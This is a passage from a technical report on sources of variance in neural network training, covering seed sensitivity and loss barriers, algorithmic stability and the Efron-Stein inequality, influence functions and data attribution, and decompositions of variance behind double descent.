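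In ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, batch perturbations of 0.01% at initialisation led to large barriers. Perturbing a single weight by a similarly small amount was also enough, although this change was well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. The same perturbations had far less effect 0.5% of the way through training, while the learning rate was still rising from zero. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10% of initialisation scale produced any barrier.

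Gaussian perturbations generally had less effect, but they also led to large barriers when applied at initialisation. The direction of a perturbation therefore matters little at the start of training but more later, so experiments with batch noise provide only limited evidence about other kinds of late disturbance, such as rounding.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that singular vectors, the directions in which a layer's weight matrix acts, may explain the barriers. Averaging two networks' weights preserves the most important singular vectors if the networks share them and largely removes them otherwise. Larger random perturbations during training raised the barrier and destroyed the agreement between singular vectors at the same time.

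In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) found similar behaviour in GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained 32 copies, and in 24 of the runs they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in a single batch, at step 200 of 9,536. At the end of training, the distance between the weights of a changed run and its unchanged twin was 44% of the distance between runs with different seeds, but the barrier was only 3% as high. The distance was almost the same whatever text the new row contained, even random characters.

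The distance between the networks' weights grew from about 1.4 roughly 50 steps after the change to 8.7 after 100 steps and 237 at the end of training. The difference in training loss peaked after about 100 steps and then fell by nearly a factor of ten. The weights can therefore keep moving apart while the losses become more alike.

### Reordered neurons or different functions

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a barrier between them. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. Its incoming weights are 1 and −1, and so are its outgoing weights. Swapping the units reverses the order of both pairs without changing the function. But averaging the weights of the two versions makes every weight zero, so the resulting network predicts 0 for every input.

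Researchers can check for such reordering by permuting one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible. According to *BUMP* (2026), Ainsworth and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can remove the barrier even between separately trained networks. Kwok and colleagues applied the same matching algorithm to their copies, but it did not lower the barriers.

This is only indirect evidence, because the algorithm minimises the distance between the weights rather than the barrier, and may miss a better permutation. Kwok and colleagues reply that the algorithm reduces barriers at least somewhat between networks with different initialisations, where more reordering is expected, but did not reduce them at all between their networks. Permutations also omit continuous symmetries, such as the rescaling of ReLU units. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU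 Networks* (2026) mentions work on these symmetries and the further problem that an averaged network's activations can vary too little even after good alignment. The algorithm found no reordering to undo in the vision transformers and BERT models that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned.

They also compared the outputs of the last hidden block with a similarity measure that ignores the order of the units. Earlier and larger perturbations made these outputs less alike, and less similar pairs of ResNets gained more from averaging their predictions. The disagreement rates measured by Jordan and by Summers and Dinneen are more direct evidence that tiny early changes led to different functions, at least in their networks, because reordering units never changes a prediction.

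### Width, warm-up, batch size and distance

In Kwok and colleagues' experiments, the most stable single variant was a ResNet-8 with fewer but wider layers and a similar number of weights. They suggest that it trains more like a network in the lazy regime, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth. Increasing the learning rate gradually over the first 20% of training instead of the first 2% also lowered the barriers. Combining the two changes lowered them further but did not eliminate barriers from perturbations at initialisation.

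The effect of batch size is unclear. The main text of *The Butterfly Effect* says that batches four times as large improved stability, in line with earlier work, while its appendix says that they raised the barriers. The large-batch networks also trained for 10,000 steps instead of 25,000, which complicates the comparison. The main text and appendix contradict each other about weight decay too.

Kwok and colleagues also tested the linear approximation with the matrix M. If curvature stayed roughly constant, a small difference in an unstable direction would grow exponentially, and the final distance would be proportional to the initial perturbation. In ResNet-20, neither the distance between the weights nor the barrier grew exponentially, and the curves for different perturbation sizes were nearly the same.

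The clearest example is a ResNet-50 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of 0.001% near the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to a distance of 40.4. The barrier was 0.00 in both cases. Multiplying the initial perturbation by M could not have predicted these distances, even if we knew every Hessian along the path.

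### Fine-tuning from a shared start

Runs that fine-tune the same pretrained model differ only after pretraining ends. On average, their spread cannot exceed what it would be if each run repeated the pretraining as well. In the ResNet-50 experiments, fine-tuning was also much more stable than training from random weights, if pretraining had lasted long enough. Fine-tuning from a checkpoint 0.24% of the way through pretraining gave barriers more like those of training from random weights.

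More pretraining did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of BERT models, from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five language tasks, QNLI and RTE, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They found the same trend when they fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. A vision transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it.

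They suggest that long pretraining may overfit the pretraining data and make the model brittle. Their evidence is that the last MultiBERT checkpoint did worst on QNLI and RTE before fine-tuning. But all the checkpoints scored between 44% and 54% on these two-way tasks, which is close to guessing, and after fine-tuning the last checkpoint was the most accurate on both. The results show that high barriers can accompany good accuracy, but they don't explain why the barriers grew. Each fine-tuning result is also an average over only two runs.

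Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights can also differ greatly in quality. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-Base and the larger BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task. After removing the variation due to the finite test set, he estimated the standard deviation of accuracy at 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for BERT-Large. Choosing the best of several runs is therefore worthwhile for BERT-Large but would gain almost nothing for BERT-Base.

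### What variance across seeds measures

The variances from separate sources of run randomness do not add up to the total, apparently because the sources interact. This interaction can be strong. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, networks disagreed on 10.7% of images when only the initialisation varied, 10.6% when only the data order varied, and 10.7% when everything varied. Written as fractions, these disagreement rates are also the variances of the predicted class.

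If the settings held fixed were typical, the law of total variance implies that each source of randomness has almost no effect on its own, and that nearly all the variance comes from the interaction between initialisation and data order. The predicted class hardly depends on data order when averaged over many initialisations, or on initialisation when averaged over many data orders.

Variance across seeds therefore mostly measures how strongly a training recipe amplifies differences, rather than how large the original differences were. A single source of randomness takes time to produce the full variance. When Jordan trained for one pass through the data, varying one source gave 25% to 40% less variance in accuracy than varying all three. After 64 passes, varying initialisation alone gave a standard deviation of 0.158 points, and varying all three gave 0.160. Variance can also fall later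 in training. Fehlauer and colleagues found that the predictions of MultiBERT models with different seeds diverged and then slowly became more alike, as did those of the larger Pythia models.

Some training recipes do preserve a direct effect of the initial weights, as in the two-weight model of the first section. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect in a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. With plain SGD at a low learning rate, increasing the scale of the initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 lowered the mean test accuracy from 85.0% to 58.6%, although the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training data at every scale. The difference remained after 5,000 passes through the training data, but a well-tuned recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation removed it.

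Ordinary seed experiments keep this scale fixed, so the variance they measure does not include its effect. Even when a recipe's mean accuracy no longer depends on the scale, its predictions can still differ with every seed. Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable but does not make training less sensitive to small changes. Jordan found that changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect to changing one weight.

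## Stability when the training data change

An engineer who fixes the seed can repeat a training run exactly, but her data set is only one of many she could have collected. Algorithmic stability measures how much the output of training changes when she removes or replaces one training example. If removing or replacing a single day of electricity demand records can shift her forecast by several gigawatts, she should distrust the forecast even if it barely depends on the seed.

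Adding noise to a finished model's weights or retraining it with a new seed doesn't test stability to changes in the data, because both leave the data unchanged. Take the two-weight model f = w₁x + w₂, trained on x = 1 with label 1. Its prediction at x = 3 has a variance of 0.5 between seeds. With the seed fixed, raising the label by 0.1 raises that prediction by exactly 0.2, wherever the weights started, so the model responds steadily to its data even though its predictions vary a lot between seeds.

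Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, adapted a standard definition, Bousquet and Elisseeff's uniform stability, to training with SGD. Training is ε-uniformly stable if, for every test example z and every two training samples S and S′ that differ in one example,

E_O[ℓ(A(S, O); z) − ℓ(A(S′, O); z)] ≤ ε,

where ℓ(w; z) is the loss on z of a network with weights w. The bound must hold for the worst choice of samples and test example, but it averages over the run randomness O. If it holds, the expected gap between training loss and test loss is also at most ε. This is because replacing a training example turns it into a test example, and stability limits how much its expected loss can then change.

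### From single examples to sampling variance

Stability concerns one example at a time, whereas sampling variance comes from redrawing all of them. The Efron-Stein inequality connects the two. Let f(S) be the prediction at a fixed input, let the n training examples be independent, and let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the sample with a fresh draw in place of example i. Then

Var(f(S)) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E(f(S) − f(S⁽ⁱ⁾))².

In *The Efron-Stein inequality for identically distributed pairs*, Baslingker and Virág (2026) credit the result to Efron and Stein (1981) and Steele (1986). One proof takes three steps.

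1. Reveal the examples one at a time, and let Dᵢ be the change in the expected prediction when example i appears. The prediction minus its mean is the sum of the Dᵢ. Each Dᵢ has mean zero given the earlier examples, so the cross terms vanish and the variance is Σ E(Dᵢ²).
2. Let Eᵢf be the average of f(S) over example i alone. Dᵢ is the average of f(S) − Eᵢf over the examples still to come. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so E(Dᵢ²) ≤ E(f(S) − Eᵢf)².
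3. The right-hand side is the variance that example i causes when the others stay fixed. Two independent draws differ by twice their variance in mean square, so it equals ½E(f(S) − f(S⁽ⁱ⁾))².

The inequality holds with equality for the sample mean. If the prediction is the average of n labels with variance σ², replacing one label changes the prediction by the difference between the old and new labels, divided by n. The expected square of this change is 2σ²/n². Summing this over the n examples and halving gives σ²/n, the variance of the mean.

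If no replacement changes the prediction by more than β, each term is at most β² and the variance is at most nβ²/2. For the mean of labels between 0 and 1, β is 1/n and the bound is 1/(2n), while the true variance is at most 1/(4n). Step 3 allows the tighter bound nβ²/4, because a variable confined to a range of width β has a variance of at most β²/4. Both bounds vanish as the data set grows only if β shrinks faster than 1/√n.

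The inequality can be very loose when examples interact. For example, if the prediction is the product of n random signs, its variance is 1 but the upper bound is n. The inequality also applies only when examples are replaced with fresh draws. Baslingker and Virág show that if examples are instead shifted slightly in the same direction, the mean squared effect of shifting all n together can be n times the sum of the mean squared effects of shifting each one alone.

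*An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for Lq Stable Learning Rules* (2019) also covers removing examples instead of replacing them. The factor of ½ then disappears, because the prediction without example i is generally a less accurate estimate of f(S) than Eᵢf. For the sample mean, the removal bound is σ²/(n − 1), slightly more than the true variance.

### Why the seed stays outside

With random training, the inequality applies to m(S), the mean prediction over all seeds for one data set. It therefore bounds the sampling variance, Var_S(m(S)). One can also include O as one more independent variable, which gives

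Var(f) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E(f(S, O) − f(S⁽ⁱ⁾, O))² + ½E(f(S, O) − f(S, O′))².

The last term is the optimisation variance. The inequality adds it as a separate term, so knowing how a model responds to changes in its training data does not bound it.

The first sum compares two runs with the same seed. If each run had its own seed, every squared difference would also include twice the optimisation variance, and the sum would give a bound of at least n times that variance. Stability proofs therefore usually couple the runs. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026), which studies training with weights of limited precision, gives both runs the same batches and random rounding decisions.

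Even with the same seed, the two runs can reach different solutions, because a tiny change early in training can be enough to separate them. The mean over seeds can still be stable, because the shifts in individual runs can cancel out.

In *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*, Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023) remove the seed's contribution to the prediction variance of very wide networks by training one extra network. They train it from the same starting weights as the first, with every label set to zero, and subtract its predictions from the first network's. In the lazy regime, the starting function contributes equally to both networks' predictions, so the subtraction cancels it. The difference equals the mean prediction over seeds, and its variance over data sets is the sampling variance. Estimating that variance still requires training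 on more than one data set, though Huang and colleagues construct confidence intervals with as few as four networks.

### How much SGD can amplify one example

Hardt and colleagues derived a bound on ε for SGD from the size and number of its steps. Their simplest bound assumes that the loss on every example is convex in the weights, that no gradient is longer than G, and that no eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds h. It also assumes that SGD uses one example per step and that the learning rate ηₜ at each step t is at most 2/h.

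Start two runs from the same weights, with the same order of examples and one example different. At a given step, SGD picks an example that both samples share with probability 1 − 1/n. A gradient step on a convex loss with this learning rate cannot move the two runs further apart. With probability 1/n, SGD picks the example that differs, and the distance grows by at most 2ηₜG. The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most (2G/n) Σηₜ. Since the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance,

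ε ≤ (2G²/n) Σηₜ.

With a constant learning rate η and k passes through the data, this is 2G²ηk, which does not depend on n. For G = 1, η = 0.01 and k = 10, it is 0.2.

Uniform stability is defined for the loss averaged over seeds, so ε can replace β in the Efron-Stein bound. The variance of this average loss on a test example, taken over data sets, is then at most nε²/2. With 50,000 training examples and ε = 0.2, the bound is 1,000, which is useless because the variance of a loss between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.25. A stability bound on the generalisation gap can therefore be informative even when the corresponding bound on variance is not.

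The result is much better if the loss is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards by at least some γ > 0 in every direction. Adding weight decay to a convex loss makes it strongly convex. For training that keeps the weights within a bounded region and uses a constant learning rate of at most 1/h, Hardt and colleagues show that ε is at most 2G²/(γn) however long training lasts. The variance bound becomes 2G⁴/(γ²n), which shrinks as the data set grows.

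Neural networks have non-convex losses, for which Hardt and colleagues need a learning rate that never rises and is at most c/t at step t. They also assume a loss between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants, the bound is

ε ≲ T^(hc/(hc + 1))/n.

The proof uses the fact that SGD typically takes many steps before it reaches the example that differs, by which time the learning rate has fallen. For ten passes over 50,000 examples, the expression is 0.014 if hc = 1 but 2.7, more than the largest possible loss, if hc = 9. A learning rate of c/t also falls by a factor of 1,000 in the first 1,000 steps. Practical schedules are quite different, and Kwok and colleagues even raised the rate at the start of training their ResNets.

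Hardt and colleagues also show that dropout lowers their bounds, because masking part of each gradient makes it shorter. This improvement applies only to stability when the data change, and the bounds don't account for any variance that the masks add between seeds. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) extends this line of work to momentum.

### Estimating the effect of an example from one model

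The bounds above describe the worst case and do not identify which examples matter. Retraining without each example in turn would identify them, but it takes n extra runs. An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example from one trained solution w*. Influence functions come from robust statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to deep learning in 2017. Let L be the average of the losses ℓᵢ over the training examples, and let H be the Hessian of L at w*.

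1. Reduce the weight of example i by minimising L(w) − uℓᵢ(w). Setting u = 1/n removes the example entirely, apart from a constant factor in the loss.
2. At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w) = u∇ℓᵢ(w).
3. Differentiate with respect to u at u = 0. This gives H(dw/du) = gᵢ, where gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ at w*.
4. Extend this rate of change to u = 1/n. The weights move by about H⁻¹gᵢ/n, and the prediction at x by about J(x)H⁻¹gᵢ/n.

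The infinitesimal jackknife squares these changes and adds them up. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) gives the general formula, in which the variance is 1/n² times the sum of the squared influences. For a trained network this is

Σᵢ (J(x)H⁻¹gᵢ/n)² = J(x)CJ(x)ᵀ, with C = (1/n)H⁻¹FH⁻¹ and F = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Averaging over inputs gives Tr(H_eff C), the trace formula for local variance. F measures the scatter of the per-example gradients, whose mean is zero at the minimum. C is the sandwich covariance from statistics, and it has the same form as the covariance Malmström and colleagues derived for models that cannot reproduce the true function. Adding noise with covariance C to the weights should imitate drawing a new training sample.

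The calculation resembles the removal form of Efron-Stein, but it replaces each retraining with a linear estimate and uses the one available sample instead of an average over samples. Suppose a model fits its single weight to the labels 40, 42, 43 and 47 by minimising half the squared error. Then w* = 43, H = 1 and gᵢ = 43 − yᵢ. The influence function predicts that removing the 47 lowers the fitted weight by 1, but the actual drop is 1.33. The jackknife variance is (9 + 1 + 0 + 16)/16 = 1.625, compared with 2.17 from the usual unbiased formula for the variance of a mean. The errors in the predicted drop and in the variance both shrink as n grows.

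Local variance cannot replace sampling variance if training could have ended at a different minimum. In the earlier linear model with three features, each training sample covered two of them, and redrawing the sample gave a global variance of 2/3. H has no inverse here, but even with a pseudoinverse, the infinitesimal jackknife gives a variance of zero because the model fits every example exactly, which makes every gᵢ zero. If one example is removed, w* still fits the rest exactly, so training continued from w* would not change the weights. Training from zero weights without that example would leave its feature's weight at 0 instead of 1.

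The failure can also occur when H is invertible. Suppose example i has the loss (w² − 1)²/4 − yᵢw, where the labels yᵢ are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. With 100 examples, the average label has a standard deviation of 0.1. Gradient descent from w = 0 ends near +1 if that average is positive and near −1 if it is negative, so the sampling variance of w is just over 1. At either solution H is about 2, and the infinitesimal jackknife estimates the variance as about 0.0025. The Efron-Stein sum is about 9, because roughly one replacement in 22 reverses the sign of the average label and moves the solution by about 2. The inequality is loose here, but it includes the effect of these rare jumps, which a calculation at one solution misses.

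### What influence functions track instead

Basu and colleagues reported in 2020 that influence functions often fail to predict the effect of retraining a deep network. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the discrepancy into five parts:

1. Retraining starts again from the initial weights, while an influence function describes a minimum near w*.
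2. Practitioners add a multiple of the identity to H so that they can invert it, which in effect penalises moving away from w*.
3. Training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so further training changes the network even if no example is missing.
4. The effect of removing an example is not exactly linear.
5. Inverting the Hessian of a large network exactly is infeasible, so the solution is approximate.

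"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the difference between influence-function estimates and retraining without an example into five parts: starting from the trained weights instead of from scratch, penalising movement away from those weights, stopping training before it converges, linearisation error, and solver error. The paper measures how much each part changed the predictions when 20 random examples were removed, one at a time. For logistic regression with weight decay, all five parts were small. For neural networks, the first three were much larger than the last two. In a small transformer language model, stopping training early mattered most. Greater width reduced the linearisation error, and removing more examples at once increased it sharply.

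The first three parts are differences between two questions, not errors in the calculation. Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that influence functions do answer, and named its solution the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). For half the squared error, it is the set of weights that minimises

(1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ; w) − f(xⱼ; w*))² − (1/n)ℓᵢ(w) + (λ/2)‖w − w*‖².

The first term keeps the predictions on the training data close to the current ones, the second raises the loss on example i, and the third keeps the weights close to w*. The PBRF describes how the current network would change if it were trained to forget one example while otherwise staying close to its current state.

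The table gives the correlations between influence estimates and the actual changes in test loss on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from the initial weights | Retraining from w* | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Influence functions agree less closely with the PBRF on the order of the examples, with a rank correlation of only 0.52 for LeNet, but they still match it far better than they match retraining. They can therefore help find mislabelled examples, which does not require predicting retraining exactly. The result is less encouraging for the infinitesimal jackknife, because squaring and adding local responses does not turn them into retraining effects.

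*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues more generally that influence has no definite value until one specifies the comparison. Two exact influence rankings of the same examples can disagree because one is based on full retraining and the other on a local update.

### The noise in leave-one-out retraining

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the poor correlations. Removing one example from a large data set changes the average trained model very little, and seed noise hides this change in a single retraining run. If v is the optimisation variance, the difference between two averages, each over R independent seeds, has a noise variance of 2v/R. When removing an example shifts the mean by a tenth of the standard deviation between seeds, R must be 200 just for the noise's standard deviation to equal the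 shift.

The experiment used UCI Concrete, a data set for predicting the strength of concrete, and a network with three hidden layers of 128 units. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects was close to zero for single runs but approached 90% for averages over hundreds of seeds. However, the predictions came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step. The experiment therefore shows that leave-one-out effects are predictable, but not that the final weights are enough to predict them.

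A separate experiment on the same data gives somewhat more support for using the final weights. The predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation became about 90% correlated late in training. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, the two methods agree in the limit except along directions in which the loss is flat, where the effect of an example can depend on the path that training took.

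Testing on more inputs does little to reduce the seed noise. As *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, one training run supplies the predictions for all test inputs, so their errors are correlated. The alternative is to train many more networks. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 runs, with 50 seeds, to measure the effects of removing just 50 text sequences from a training set of 1,024. Each pair of runs being compared shared its initial weights and batch order.

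*Under the Influence* (2026) notes that leave-one-out effects can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples. If a data set contains two copies of an example, removing either one may barely change the prediction, while removing both changes it a lot.

### Examples that change the spread

Since retraining gives a distribution of models, Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the influence of a training example as the difference between the distributions of a prediction when models are trained with and without it. One can compare the means or variances of the two distributions, or use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

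These measures can disagree completely. If the label in the two-weight model is 0 instead of 1, and the starting weights are still independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, training on x = 1 gives a prediction at x = 3 with mean 0 and variance 0.5. Without this example, the weights keep their starting values, and the prediction has mean 0 and variance 2.5. Removing the example therefore leaves the mean unchanged but makes the variance five times as large. An influence function predicts no change in either, because every trained model fits the example exactly.

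Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case when they fitted networks to a curve with one input variable. Removing one training point shifted the mean prediction at a chosen input more than removing any other point did. Removing a different point shifted that mean only modestly but sharply increased the spread of predictions between runs.

In the UCI Concrete experiment, unrolled differentiation was used to predict, from the original networks, the new distribution after a fixed subset of the data was removed. The predicted distribution was closer than the original one to that of retrained networks, both in its mean and in Wasserstein distance. On MNIST, influence functions identified training images whose removal reduces the variance but hardly changes the mean, and retraining confirmed the effect.

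The researchers also ranked 20 random subsets, each containing 10% of the training data, by the effect of removing them. The two subsets with the most influence on the mean and the two with the most influence on the variance overlapped by 8% for Concrete and 11% for MNIST, close to the 10% expected from random rankings. But each distribution was estimated from only 50 networks, so estimation error could explain part of the disagreement between the rankings. Only unrolled differentiation captured the changes in variance well in these broader tests, so the success of influence functions on selected MNIST images may not carry over elsewhere.

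### Scores that depend on the order of the data

The estimated influence of an example can vary from run to run. *F-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya et al., 2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images received a high influence score when it came early and a much lower one when it came later. Influence functions and two other attribution methods also selected inconsistent sets of influential examples across several seeds.

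Even when two examples have the same average score over seeds, which one matters more can depend on how many models will be trained. Panda and colleagues imagine that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise has no effect. The mean effects are equal. Someone who will train once may prefer to remove the first, but someone who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second.

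f-INE defines an example's influence by how easily a statistical test can tell the results of training with the example from the results of training without it. If both distributions of results are normal with the same spread, influence is the difference between their means in standard deviations. f-INE estimates it in one training run by comparing gradients from batches that include the example with gradients from batches that do not.

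In a test of f-INE on the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuning data included 50 added biased instructions about one topic. The 20% of examples with the highest f-INE scores included over 60% of the biased instructions, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that averages gradient similarities. Over three seeds, the standard deviation of the f-INE scores relative to their mean was 64% lower than for LESS. The f-INE scores were therefore more repeatable and more useful for finding the biased instructions, but the test did not show that they predict the effect of retraining. The gradients come from successive stages of one training run, so their spread may differ from the spread between separate runs.

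All these methods assume that removing an example leaves the rest of the data unchanged. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) considers systems that influence their own future data, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own actions. Removing an early observation then changes later actions and therefore later observations. Rege gives an example in which an observation's effect has one sign if the later data stay fixed and the opposite sign if the altered model collects new data. Because later observations depend on earlier ones, the Efron-Stein inequality, which requires independence, does not apply directly.

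## Double descent seen from both sides

As a model grows, its test error can fall, rise to a peak and then fall again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the model can fit its training data exactly. This pattern became known as double descent after a 2019 paper by Belkin and colleagues. Similar peaks can appear when researchers vary the amount of training data or the length of training instead of the model's size.

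The usual explanation for double descent is that global variance rises towards the threshold and falls beyond it. Researchers disagree about which part of the global variance is responsible, mostly because they divide up the same total in different ways. They have attributed double descent to the training data, the initialisation, the label noise and even the bias.

### Two data sets and two initialisations

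Suppose an engineer trains a network on each of two data sets, using the same two initialisations for both, and gets these predictions for one input:

| | Initialisation 1 | Initialisation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Data set A | 0 | 2 |
| Data set B | 2 | 0 |

The mean is 1 and the total variance is 1. Conditioning on the data, as Neal and colleagues did, gives a variance of 1 within each data set and equal averages for A and B, so the initialisation seems to cause all the variance. Conditioning on the initialisation instead gives a variance of 1 within each column and equal column averages, so the data seem to cause all of it.

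Both calculations are correct. A new initialisation raises the prediction by 2 on one data set and lowers it by 2 on the other, so on average it has no effect, and the same is true of a new data set. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, give this joint effect a term of its own. In this report's notation, their symmetric decomposition is

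V_S = Var(E[f | S]), V_O = Var(E[f | O]), V_SO = Var(f) − V_S − V_O.

V_S is the variance due to the data alone, V_O is the variance due to the run randomness alone, and V_SO is the variance due to the interaction between the two. In the example, V_S and V_O are 0 and V_SO is 1. Conditioning on the data adds V_SO to the optimisation variance, and conditioning on the initialisation adds it to the sampling variance. Averaging the predictions over either factor removes V_SO. In the example, the predictions average 1 over the two initialisations for each data set, and over the two data sets for each initialisation.

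The interaction can also be small. The engineer's earlier electricity forecasts were 40 and 42 gigawatts on one data set and 43 and 47 on the other. If she used the same two seeds for both data sets, V_S is 4, V_O is 2.25 and V_SO is 0.25.

The same decomposition applies to two sources of randomness between runs, such as initialisation and data order. Varying only one source produces that source's own term plus the interaction, so adding the two results counts the interaction twice. If the settings held fixed were typical, the interaction was roughly 63% of the variance for the language model with 300 million weights in the first section, which leaves 23% for initialisation's own term and 14% for data order's.

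### The random-feature model

Adlam and Pennington calculated every term for a network with one hidden layer. The weights into the hidden units are random and stay fixed, and they serve as the initialisation. Ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights, fits only the output weights. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a linear function of them plus noise. With N hidden units and n training examples, the interpolation threshold is at N = n.

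To get exact formulas, they let the number of examples, the number of hidden units and the input dimension grow together in fixed proportions. They also split the data into the inputs X and the label noise ε, which gives seven variance terms instead of three. Two of these, V_ε and V_Oε, vanish in the limit.

Without a ridge penalty, the bias falls as the network widens to the threshold and stays constant beyond it. V_O, V_X and V_Xε also stay finite. Only V_XO, the interaction between inputs and initialisation, and V_XOε, which also involves the label noise, diverge. Both grow in inverse proportion to the distance from the threshold. Label noise makes the peak worse but is not needed to produce it, because V_XO still diverges when the labels contain no noise and V_XOε disappears.

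A network with a single hidden unit shows how this can happen. Let the correct answer be the first coordinate of the input, and let there be one training example, whose label is 1. The unit outputs z, the dot product of its weights with the input, and training sets the output weight to 1/z so that the prediction matches the label. At the test input (1, 0), where the correct answer is 1, the predictions are:

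| | Hidden weights (1, −0.9) | Hidden weights (1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Training input (1, 1) | 10 | 0.53 |
| Training input (1, −1) | 0.53 | 10 |

A prediction of 10 occurs when the hidden weights are almost perpendicular to the training input. Then z is 0.1, so the output weight must be 10 to fit the label. Neither the input nor the hidden weights are unusual on their own, so all of the variance, 22.4, comes from their interaction.

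The second descent appears in this small example when the network has both hidden units, which makes it overparameterised. The shortest output weight vector that fits the label predicts 0.55 for either training input. At least one unit now responds strongly to each input, so fitting the label no longer requires a large output weight.

If one trains networks with k_O initialisations on each of k_S data sets and averages all the predictions, the terms of the decomposition become V_O/k_O, V_S/k_S and V_SO/(k_O k_S). Either ensembling, which averages over initialisations, or bagging, which averages over training samples, can therefore remove the peak. For a fixed number of networks, the best ratio k_S/k_O is V_S/V_O. In Adlam and Pennington's model, this ratio usually favours ensembling when the networks are narrow and bagging when they are wide.

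Their version of bagging assumes a fresh training sample for each group of networks. Someone with that much data could also train one network on all of it, which would move the threshold. Ordinary bagging uses bootstrap samples, so the formula describes it only approximately.

### Why the published explanations differ

d'Ascoli, Refinetti and colleagues (2020), in *Double Trouble in Double Descent*, studied nearly the same model and concluded that label noise and initialisation cause the whole peak. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not rigorous, but simulations with 200 input dimensions agreed closely with their formulas.

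They first measure the variance from label noise with the inputs and initialisation held fixed, then the remaining variance from the initialisation with the inputs held fixed, and attribute the rest to the sampling of the inputs. Each interaction is therefore counted under whichever of its sources comes first in this order. As Adlam and Pennington show, the noise variance includes V_XOε and the initialisation variance includes V_XO, while the sampling variance is only V_X, which stays finite. The two papers agree on the total variance and on the bias.

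Other orders give other culprits:

| Accounting | V_XO counts as | V_XOε counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Average over label noise only | Bias | Variance |
| Condition on the data, as Neal and colleagues did | Optimisation variance | Optimisation variance |
| Condition on the initialisation | Sampling variance | Sampling variance |
| d'Ascoli and colleagues | Initialisation variance | Noise variance |
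| Adlam and Pennington | Interaction | Interaction |

Mei and Montanari, who worked on the same kind of model in 2019, found that the bias diverges. This is because they averaged only over label noise, so their bias includes variation between initialisations.

Adlam and Pennington object that names such as "noise variance" mislead, because an ensemble over initialisations removes the divergence in the noise variance even though every network trains on the same noisy labels. The objection is sound if the aim is to find a cause, but the sequential accounting is still convenient for someone who has one data set and can change only the seed. d'Ascoli and colleagues use it to derive how an ensemble's error falls as the number of networks grows. They find that in the limit of infinitely many networks, the error stays constant beyond the threshold.

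*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) explains this flat curve under much weaker assumptions about the random features. Beyond the threshold, an infinite ensemble trained on one data set without a ridge penalty makes the same predictions as a single infinitely wide model. The optimisation variance is then the mean squared distance between a finite model and the infinitely wide one.

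Both 2020 papers analyse models whose features do not change during training. To test real networks, d'Ascoli and colleagues trained five-layer networks on a simplified two-class version of CIFAR-10. Close to the lazy regime, the error of an ensemble of 20 networks was roughly flat beyond the threshold, as the theory predicts. Further from the lazy regime, the ensemble's error dipped near the threshold and then rose with width. The random-feature account of the second descent is therefore incomplete for networks that learn features.

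### Newer evidence

In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) tested averaging on convolutional networks. They trained five-layer networks, with widths up to 64 times the smallest, on CIFAR-10 after replacing 20% of the labels with random ones. All runs used the same images and the same wrong labels. The average test loss of single networks had a clear peak near the threshold.

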